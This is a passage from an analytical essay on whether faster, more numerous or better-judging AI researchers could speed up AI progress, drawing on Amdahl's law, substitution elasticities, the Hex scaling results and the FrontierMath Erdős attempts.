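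How much extra labour helps depends on F, and especially on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can use more of one input to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight, and that compute stays fixed while labour grows 900-fold, because there are thirty times as many researchers, each working thirty times as fast. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 240-fold. If σ is 1, it grows 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it, because the company runs out of compute to test ideas.

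Whitfill and Wu concluded that a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but implausible if it is below. In the second case, an explosion would require φ to be above 1, which means progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff and no AI researchers.

This formula treats labour as a single quantity, so it can't distinguish a thirtyfold gain in speed from a thirtyfold gain in numbers. AI 2027 estimates that the gain in speed would make research about 7 times faster and the gain in numbers about 3 times faster, which correspond to exponents of 0.57 and 0.32. A fast researcher can use the result of one idea when choosing the next, whereas researchers working in parallel have to choose before they see one another's results.

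Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, applies when a speedup reaches only part of a job. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job goes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times as fast. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the project goes slightly less than twice as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Some critics argue on these grounds that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, AI software can't improve more than ten times as fast as before.

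Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that Amdahl's law applies to how quickly a company gets through its present tasks, and that the company can also progress faster by choosing better tasks. They imagined a company whose staff spend half their time implementing experiments, and an AI that is far better than people at selecting experiments but can't help implement them. If the company learned five times as much from each experiment the AI chose, it would progress at least five times as fast, even if each took just as long to implement. I. J. Good's machine designer would avoid the law's limit in the same way, by needing fewer attempts.

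This reply seems right, but it depends on better judgment. Faster AIs and additional copies shorten the tasks that AI can do, while choosing experiments better reduces how often the company has to do the slow tasks. Extra labour overcomes the law's limit only if more thought about each experiment leads to better choices. Some delays, such as the final training run for each new model, would remain however well the AI chose.

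### When only people can do some of the tasks

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objected to a different feature of the standard formula, which is that it treats labour as a single quantity. This implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he pointed out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

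Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, so all the human researchers work on the remaining 10%. If extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another, the company's research capacity rises tenfold, which is the limit under Amdahl's law. In his main calculation, he assumed that tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of 0.61. That raises the limit to about 370 times the capacity of the human staff. A small change in which tasks count as indispensable can therefore affect research capacity more than any plausible number of AI copies.

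Automating more tasks doesn't help for long either, unless the amount of AI labour also grows. If a company's AIs can do three times as much work as its human staff, its total capacity can't exceed four times that of the staff. It reaches this limit when AI can do 75% of the tasks, and automating the rest only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli concluded that a software-only intelligence explosion needs rapid improvement in both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip.

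When he varied his inputs across the range of published evidence, both were fast enough in 49% of the simulations. Work per chip was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. He warned that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which is the main obstacle in AI 2027's estimate.

His two categories do not correspond to speed, numbers and quality. An AI that does a task better counts as producing more work per chip, as does one that does it faster or more cheaply. Better judgment raises the share of automated tasks only if it lets AI do something that previously needed a person. So within a single task, many mediocre attempts can still replace one excellent one, although Tadepalli found this easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

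### Can extra researchers make up for missing chips?

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. This suggests that plentiful AI labour could make up for a fixed stock of chips.

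However, the most advanced models also grew enormously, and experiments may have to grow with them to provide useful information about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that uses the number of experiments near the scale of the best current models as the input, instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also increases.

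The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and no separate figures for research compute. The researchers assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, because the news site The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which leaves little for wages and chip prices to explain except headcount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its R&D compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different fixed ratio wouldn't change the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could.

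The second version leaves one way around the shortage, which is to run smaller experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. People already use this method, so it changes the outlook only if AIs are better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. Such AIs could keep shrinking their experiments, so getting around the shortage again depends on quality.

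In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compared three imaginary companies with the same total compute instead of using formulas. NormalCorp is like a future AI company, with 4,000 employees who work for a year. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 employees, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class employees who work for fifty years, which represents one calendar year at fifty times human speed.

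SlowCorp would presumably achieve very little. Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that NormalCorp could match its total progress in a tenth of the year or less. They argued that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, because the step between those two is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Their best guess was a 20-fold speedup. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping much.

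One possible explanation is that researchers duplicate more of each other's work as their numbers grow. Greenblatt and Lifland allowed for this by making the first increase in staff fivefold and the second fifty-fold. With an exponent of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each is worth a factor of about 3. Another possible explanation is that people need time to get started on a project, so they may get much less than a fiftieth of a year's work done in a week.

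A more serious explanation is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. A wheat farmer would lose most of the harvest with a hundredth of the usual water, but would gain hardly anything from a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt and Lifland doubted that AI research is like this, because the compute used in the field had grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since the image-recognition network AlexNet, about twelve years earlier, and had remained useful throughout. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, replied that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number had not grown in the same way. If nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, extra compute might have stopped helping long ago. The two estimates of σ reflect the same disagreement.

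The guess of 20 is also hard to reconcile with AI 2027. With the exponents implied by the SAR estimate, fifty times the speed gives a factor of 9.4 and fifty times the staff gives 3.5. Multiplied by 2.5 for quality, that comes to about 80. This figure includes no deduction for lost diversity, because Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that AutomatedCorp had overcome that problem. The two estimates differ by a factor of four even though Lifland worked on both, but Greenblatt did most of the work on the guess of 20.

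### Many copies or fast ones?

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to trade the number of AI copies it runs against their speed. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies, at 400 tokens per second each, together produce 80 million tokens per second. If the company could make this trade without losing any output, the same chips could run 40,000 copies at 2,000 tokens per second or two million at 40.

In practice, replacing many slow copies with fewer fast ones usually raises the cost per token, because a chip that runs many slow copies together can read the model's weights from memory once and use them for all of the copies. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that an AI researcher needs about ten H100s to run at fifty times human speed and a fifth of an H100 to run at human speed. They noted that this fiftyfold ratio ignores the savings from running more slowly. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a company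 might have a small number of specialised chips that could run some copies at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

If the SAR estimate is roughly right, with exponents of 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for numbers, a company gains from making its copies ten times as fast, provided it can still run more than about one-sixtieth as many. The AI Futures Project later estimated that a tenfold gain in speed is worth a hundredfold gain in numbers for coding labour, which favours speed even more. The two estimates come from overlapping groups of forecasters, not from experiments.

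A company can also gain speed by combining copies, as OpenBrain does when its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 faster agents. Some of the speed in these forecasts also comes from longer hours. Greenblatt and Lifland's fiftyfold speed includes a factor of 3 because AIs don't sleep or take weekends off, and a further gain from giving easy tasks to weaker, faster models.

Gains in model quality can also be roughly converted into extra copies. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Older estimates of how far extra computation can replace a better model imply that one more ECI point has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies. Ten points would then be equivalent to running between 4.5 and 20 times as many copies. These estimates combine two studies of different tasks and models. They also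 assume that enough copies of a weaker model can replace a better one, which Tadepalli disputes for research as a whole.

A company must also decide how many chips to move from experiments to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. They thought running AI researchers was probably still a small part of research spending, but no company has published the figure. As that part grows, a company has to give up more experiments to get additional labour.

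### What AI companies measured in 2026

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is more than half of the 50,000 that OpenBrain has in AI 2027. But these agents are far from SARs. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the areas Anthropic rated had reached full autonomy.

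The 26% figure describes who does the work, and it can't be converted directly into a speedup in research. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 task categories and weighted them by staff time, as Tadepalli reports, but published only the totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remaining 74% includes the tasks that limit the overall pace.

Output has grown faster than anything closer to progress. Cunningham and colleagues collected several measurements:

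- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- A document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview reported a productivity gain of roughly four times, by the staff's own estimates.
- Technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

These figures come from different groups and use different definitions, so the gaps between them don't show how much of the extra code is wasted. But Amdahl's law would predict gaps of about this size. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and AI made only that part eight times as fast, the engineer would finish all their work about 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at the company. More coding agents would lengthen the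 review queue, unless their code needs less review or another AI can review it.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to calculate whether AI contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, a model trained on the same compute gains about 6.5 ECI points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that gain has to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. They estimated the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 6.5 points make research less than twice as productive, which is too little to sustain the acceleration.

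The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it may be much too high or too low. The researchers also found signs that it was rising. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. If effort has lately grown faster than that, for example because companies use much more compute to run AI researchers, each unit of effort produces less progress than they assumed.

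Nobody has yet measured the separate effects of speed, numbers and quality inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues proposed that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, possibly using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they would show whether managers think labour or compute is holding them back.

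## Can enough thinking time replace better judgment?

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave speed and judgment separate multipliers, but an argument about computers suggests that better judgment is a kind of speed. A program is a list of simple steps, so a patient person with enough paper and time can carry out any program by hand. If a brilliant researcher's thinking is a computation, a mediocre researcher could carry out the same computation, only much more slowly.

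### The universality argument

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks human brains are universal in this sense. In *David Deutsch*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". He thought people could overcome both limits, because any technology that lets another being think faster could speed up human thinking too.

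No real brain or computer has unlimited memory, so none is strictly universal. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch called the computer he was speaking on a very good approximation of a universal one, because the conversation needed far less memory than it had. People can also add memory as they need it by writing things down.

Bostrom argued from deficits such as amusia that other minds might have specialised circuits that people lack. Deutsch replies that a circuit only computes which signals to send to the rest of the brain. If someone were born without the circuit for mathematical insight, an artificial device could compute the same signals, and that person would gain the ability.

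The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the obstacle is speed or memory, Deutsch argued, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If it is anything else, Deutsch thought, Rees was claiming that the world can't be explained, which is close to an appeal to the supernatural.

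Deutsch's claim was about the kinds of thinking that people and AIs can do in principle, which is weaker than claiming that "quality is only speed". He accepted that people couldn't solve many travelling salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. He also mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin. The man is capable of learning it, but Deutsch expected that he never would, because he doesn't want it enough to put in the work. Two minds can therefore have the same range, in Deutsch's sense, even if one of them will never get to most of it. But a forecast of AI research has to predict what a mind will do by some date.

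### When "possible" takes too long

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an example from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. Suppose someone wants to know whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could generate every string of that length, about 2^n of them, and check whether any is a valid proof. This method needs no mathematical insight. But if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finishes.

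Greater speed hardly helps. Each extra symbol doubles the number of strings, so in the same time a computer a thousand times as fast could handle proofs only about ten symbols longer, and one a million times as fast only about twenty. By contrast, a method that needed n² steps for a proof of n symbols would take a million steps for a proof of 1,000 symbols. Computer scientists call the first kind of growth exponential and the second polynomial.

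Checking a proof is quick even when finding it is slow. Nobody has proved that finding must be slower (the question of whether P equals NP), but nearly all experts in the field assume that it is. Aaronson wrote that if P equaled NP, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Mathematicians find long proofs by ignoring almost every possible string, so good judgment in this kind of search consists largely of knowing what to skip.

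Time can still replace judgment if the searcher can recognize partial success. Aaronson compared evolution with the creationists' image of a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. The expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution keeps each small improvement and builds on it, and in simulations such processes often find good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. But he thought complexity theory was far from being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve.

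Suppose a research project to develop a new training method involves twenty yes-or-no choices. If each choice shows its effect separately, a patient researcher with poor judgment needs about twenty tests. If nothing works until all twenty choices are right, the same researcher may need a million tests. The second case resembles the problems with interdependent parts that Bostrom reserved for quality superintelligence.

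Such differences may not matter at all in arguments about what is possible in principle. Aaronson imagined a table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits, along with what a given person would say next. A computer could pass for that person just by looking up entries. The program is possible in theory because the table is finite, but the table wouldn't fit inside the observable universe.

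*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes the same objection to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. If the rules are a lookup table, the table grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and the man couldn't find answers fast enough to fool anyone.

### Running a program is not finding it

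The universality argument has a second gap. A person can run a better mind's program by hand only once they have it, and an AI company trying to build a better researcher is still looking for that program. Listing all possible programs and testing each one would be another exponential search.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. One commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* supposed that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that even small inputs give enormous numbers, but he still couldn't say anything meaningful about the result. Another said that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, and so could have carried out any computation. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and he couldn't have worked out a step he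 had forgotten.

A defender of Deutsch replied that the quoted passages don't equate understanding with computation. The first commenter accepted this but objected that if understanding is more than computation, the universality of computers gives no reason to think human understanding is universal. This objection seems right. Deutsch needs his separate argument that everything in the world can be explained to people, because that claim doesn't follow from the mathematics of computers.

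Researchers use what they understand about one result to choose the next experiment. Someone who carried out a brilliant colleague's reasoning by hand, without understanding it, would be no better able to continue the research once the instructions ran out. This wouldn't matter if research ended with one result, since a company can profit from an algorithm that nobody understands.

### Speeding up the mind or the world

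These replies concern extreme cases. Hutter (2012) considered ordinary ones in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, where he asked what happens when a mind, its surroundings or both run faster.

If a mind and its environment speed up equally, the mind will make the same decisions as before. People in a simulated world wouldn't notice that their computer had become ten times as fast unless they could see outside the simulation, where everything would seem to slow down.

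If the surroundings speed up and the mind does not, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter gives the example of a worker with very slow colleagues. If they answered sooner, the worker would get more done and could make better-informed choices, until the information arrived too fast to use.

If a mind speeds up but the world around it doesn't, it has more time to think about each observation. Hutter expected this to produce better decisions, but perhaps only up to a limit, because a given amount of information supports only so many conclusions. AI research mostly fits this case. A fast AI can reanalyse yesterday's test run a hundred times before today's run finishes, but it will probably learn more from the first few analyses than from the last fifty.

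Speed alone can improve decisions, which makes it hard to separate from intelligence. If a chess program has three minutes for a move, running it on a faster computer lets it examine more positions and usually choose a better move. From the moves alone, its opponent can't tell whether the computer is faster or the program is better. Hutter considered a different case, in which two programs always give the same answers but one gives them sooner, and doubted that the faster one should count as more intelligent.

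Hutter pointed out that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Some would reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined settings if they had unlimited computation, but on realistic learning problems they often level off below it. He concluded that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

The difference also depends on the task. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses can differ only in speed, since neither can improve on the other's choices. Chess could also be played perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game, but no existing computer could do this.

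### A working test

We can still separate speed from quality by giving minds different amounts of time. *Superintelligence 5* suggested plotting, for each task, how performance rises as a mind improves in different ways. A related test plots the share of problems a mind solves against the time it is allowed for each.

A pure speed advantage shifts the whole curve of performance against thinking time sideways. If one researcher thinks ten times as fast as another but is otherwise identical, the fast one always achieves in one hour what the other achieves in ten. A quality advantage changes the curve's shape. The better mind's curve may level off higher, or the weaker mind may need so much more time on hard problems that no realistic speedup would be enough.

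Suppose an ordinary researcher could eventually solve 60% of a set of problems, and solves half of those, or 30%, within eight hours. Suppose the curve follows a simple formula, where t is the number of hours allowed:

share solved = 60% × t ÷ (t + 8)

A fast researcher has the same abilities but works ten times as fast, so t becomes 10t. A third researcher works at normal speed but has better judgment, which raises the 60% to 90%.

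| Time allowed | Ordinary researcher | Ten times as fast | Better judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7% | 33% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| 80 hours | 55% | 59% | 82% |
| 800 hours | 59% | 60% | 89% |

The fast researcher does best in a short test, and the one with better judgment does best in a long test. Their curves cross at about 13.6 hours. A benchmark with a single time limit can't show which kind of advantage an AI has, and the choice of limit may decide which researcher scores higher.

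The speedup that the ordinary researcher would need to match the one with better judgment also changes with the deadline. It is 1.6 times for a one-hour deadline, 3 times for eight hours and 24 times for 15 hours. From 16 hours onwards, no speedup is enough, because the researcher with better judgment has already solved 60% of the problems. In the extreme case of Vinge's dog, if the curve for human insights stays at zero, a speedup changes nothing, because it only shifts the curve sideways.

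Quality can also matter where both minds would eventually succeed. Suppose a training method works only if every yes-or-no choice in it is right, and someone with good judgment can settle half of the choices without testing them. With twenty choices, that leaves about a thousand combinations to test instead of a million, so good judgment is equivalent to roughly a thousandfold speedup. With a hundred choices, the equivalent speedup is about 10^15. At a billion tests per second, the person with good judgment would finish within two weeks, while someone without it would need 40 trillion years.

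The exchange rate therefore suggests a difference in speed if it stays the same as problems get harder, and in quality if it keeps climbing. The thirtyfold task speed in AI 2027 could come from either, and comparing easy tasks with hard ones would help show which.

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran into the same problem with their progress multiplier, which compares AI with people working alone. The multiplier is infinite for a discovery that people could never make. They weren't sure how to handle this, and suggested reading a multiplier of a million as an average over some domains where it is a thousand, some where it is much higher and some where it is infinite. But an average that includes infinity is infinite, so the million can't be a literal average.

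The test has limits. A curve that looks flat after a hundred hours might rise again after a thousand, for example if the researcher spends the time learning a new field. The apparent size of an advantage also depends on the scale. Hutter imagined scoring a chess program either by I, where 1 is perfect play, or by 1 ÷ (1 − I). An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 on the first scale is a jump from 100 to 1,000 on the second. He found the first scale more plausible. Counting solved problems avoids some of this difficulty, but the result then depends on who chose the problems.

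### Chess, Hex and the price of a search

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would never be as good as the best chess programs even if he studied chess for billions of years. They gave no data for this, but used it to argue that better algorithms may reach levels of ability that older ones never would, however much computation the older ones had. In terms of the test, they claimed that Carlsen's curve levels off below the program's.

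That seems likely if Carlsen studies first and then has to play at normal speed, because his memory and his time per move are limited. It is wrong if he can take as long as he likes over each move and follow the program's instructions on paper. If the program performs ten trillion basic operations per move and Carlsen performs one every ten seconds, he would need about three million years per move, or 127 million years for a game of forty moves. But a clerk who had never seen a chessboard could do the same work and play equally well, because all the skill would come from the program.

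In much less than a century, people invented chess programs that beat every human player. Human thought had the indirect reach that Bostrom described, even though no human player could match the programs directly. It helped that chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let the programmers test each version easily.

The best measurement of how thinking time trades against trained skill comes from another board game, Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. When such a program chooses a move, its network evaluates positions, and a search explores how the game might continue. More training improves the network's judgment, and a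 larger search gives the program more time to think.

Jones saved each network at several stages of training and, for some of those trained on the 9×9 board, varied the size of the search from 1 node to 512, where each node is roughly one position considered. Ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much in search, until the search was down to a single node. If that rate holds over the whole range, going from 1 node to 512 is equivalent to about 200 times as much training.

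Within this range, better training looks much like extra speed, because a tenfold increase in training shifts the curve sideways by a roughly constant factor. But each trained network's playing strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so the gains eventually tailed off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to the results of one of Jones's networks, and the formula accurately predicted the effect of larger searches. The network was always trained with 64-node searches, and its weights were fixed during the test, so the changes in strength came entirely from the search.

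Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength that might indicate a key insight, but strength rose smoothly with computation. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers, the player with twice the computation drew twice as many, and the highest number won. This may mean that a stronger Hex program just has more strategies to pick from, though Jones treated the similarity as a coincidence pending tests on other games.

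Applying the rate of 10 to 15 to AI research is risky. A Hex program has the rules, so it can simulate any line of play and determine with certainty who won. A researcher can look ahead only by predicting what an experiment will show, which takes research taste. If the predictions are bad, a longer search mostly produces more detailed plans for the wrong experiments.

Jones was surprised that thinking time could replace training so easily. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all of them. Which takes less computation therefore depends on how often someone uses the network. At his rate, ten times as much training adds nine times the original training computation and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search computation. The extra training reduces total computation if searching would otherwise use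 more than about 9.6 times the original training computation.

### When a language model thinks for longer

Companies face the same choice with language models. The usual training recipe balances a model's size against the amount of data, on the assumption that the model will make one attempt at each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that if the model will make several attempts, it is better to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more data than in the usual recipe. A smaller model needs less computation for each attempt. The desired mix of thinking time and trained skill can therefore affect which model a company builds.

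A language model can also spend more time on a single attempt by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no general law for how much extra computation helps while a model is answering. Researchers have derived rules for particular methods, such as generating several answers to the same question, but each method guides the model differently. The benefit also depends on factors such as the difficulty of the question and the accuracy of the feedback the model receives.

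Inaccurate feedback can make longer thinking harmful. Suppose a model reviews each of its answers, and each review corrects 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones. If 50% of its first answers are right, one review raises this to 55%, but if 80% are right, the same review lowers it to 76%. With repeated reviews, both figures approach 67%. To end up above that, the model would have to judge its own work better rather than review it more often.

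RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR published in 2024, compared human experts with AI agents at different time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over separate attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. This crossover, like the one in the example above, suggests that the agents' early lead came from speed. The result doesn't show what either side could do in 32 hours of continuous work.

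These scores come from 2024 models. If OpenAI's description of its research intern is right, the point where people overtake the AIs, if there still is one, has probably moved to longer tasks. Whether that point exists matters more for comparing speed with quality than where it is. To find out, someone would have to give people and AIs the same open-ended problem and weeks to work on it.

### Steps that have to come one after another

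Extra thinking time can come from greater speed or more copies, but some problems require greater speed. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls these problems inherently serial because each step needs the result of the one before. Its examples include physical systems, decisions made in sequence and cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at each step based on their neighbours' states.

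Suppose a single mind is calculating the state of a row of 1,000 cells after a million steps, and takes one second to update the whole row. It will finish in about twelve days. A thousand copies can take one cell each, which shortens each step if they exchange results quickly enough. But however many copies there are, they can't start the second half of the steps until they have finished the first half. Once there is a copy for every cell, adding more doesn't speed up the work. A mind a thousand times as fast would finish the whole calculation in 17 minutes.

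Someone with better judgment can sometimes find a shortcut. To add up the numbers from 1 to a million, a person could do a million additions, or share them among many people and then add their totals. Someone who knows the formula n(n + 1) ÷ 2 needs only three operations. But for some automata, the quickest way to learn the outcome may be to go through every step. One computer can solve what are called P-complete problems in polynomial time, but even a huge number of processors probably can't solve them dramatically faster, though this is unproved, like the assumption that P differs from NP.

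Research often involves chains of decisions in which each depends on the last. If a project requires thirty such decisions and each takes a day of thought, one researcher needs thirty days. A thousand copies of that researcher may make each decision a little better, but they also need thirty days unless they can split up the thinking within each one. A researcher thirty times as fast needs one day. One with better judgment might see that twenty of the decisions are unnecessary and finish in ten days. When a decision also depends on an experiment, neither faster thinking nor more copies can remove the time the experiment takes.

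A language model computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before it writes something down. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* builds on an earlier proposal that any model whose work can be fully parallelised must fail on inherently serial problems. A model can get round this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token can use the ones before it.

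A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs about a million sequential steps. At 400 tokens per second, the speed AI 2027 assumed for OpenBrain's copies, this takes 25 seconds. A thousand copies writing ten tokens each, without reading one another's work, would produce the same number of tokens in a fortieth of a second, but none could follow a chain of reasoning longer than a thousand steps.

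## Can many copies together judge better than one?

Copies that don't read one another's work can't follow a longer chain of reasoning than a single copy, but they may still reach better answers. They can attempt the same problem until one succeeds. They can also produce many ideas for someone to choose from, or make separate estimates that are then averaged. How much an extra copy helps depends on which of these they are doing.

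### Trying until something works

Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the other attempts. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it, and five thousand give it 99%. More attempts don't help if its chance on each one is zero.

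The copies can work at the same time or in turn. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) proves that, for a set of different models, either method fails only if every model fails. Working in turn is slower but can be cheaper, because the user can stop at the first success. The expected cost is lowest if the user starts with the model that has the smallest ratio of cost to chance of success.

All this assumes that someone can recognise a right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues let a coding model try to fix each of a set of real software bugs up to 250 times. The share it fixed at least once rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and the researchers could identify the working fixes by running the tests that came with each program. Other models solved more than 95% of a set of mathematical word problems at least once in 10,000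 attempts. But without an automatic check, the researchers had to pick an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, and both methods stopped improving within several hundred attempts.

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check every step of a proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none.

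On its own, a score of two to zero could easily be luck, since a model with a 3% chance on every conjecture would score zero in about 13% of such tests. However, Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting the first run, Astra solved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. A model as good as Astra would be very unlikely to miss both. Sol, at least, did not lack computation either. It costs about half as much per token as Astra, so the same $300 bought about twice as many tokens.

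The further attempts solved three new conjectures, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) put the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions. Astra also made between two and five attempts on each of another 56 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them.

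In 192 attempts on 61 conjectures, Astra succeeded 14 times, but it solved only five different conjectures. If all the conjectures had been equally hard, the successes would have been spread over about thirteen. Astra's chance of success per attempt therefore varies a lot between conjectures. For the 56 it never solved, the chance could be zero or it could be 1%, because an AI with a 1% chance would still fail three times in a row 97% of the time. This difference matters a great deal when many copies are available, because a thousand attempts, costing about $300,000 per conjecture, would almost certainly succeed if the chance were 1% but would be useless if it were zero.

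Two months after the benchmark's release, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released in October 2026. Epoch's list doesn't include the number of attempts behind OpenAI's proofs, so readers can't use it to separate the effect of a better model from that of more copies.

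### Picking the best idea

Most research ideas don't simply succeed or fail. Suppose that their quality follows a bell curve and that a company wants the best of N ideas. On a bell curve, the share of ideas more than z standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2). The best idea lies about where only one of the N is left, which gives

N × e^(−z²/2) ≈ 1, so z ≈ √(2 ln N)

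This is a slight overestimate at realistic sizes. The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Generating a hundred times as many ideas therefore improves the company's best idea by only about 1.3 standard deviations.

How much that matters depends on how widely ideas vary in value. If each standard deviation triples an idea's value, an improvement of 1.3 standard deviations makes the best idea about four times as valuable. That is a large gain in research, but small relative to a hundredfold increase in staff.

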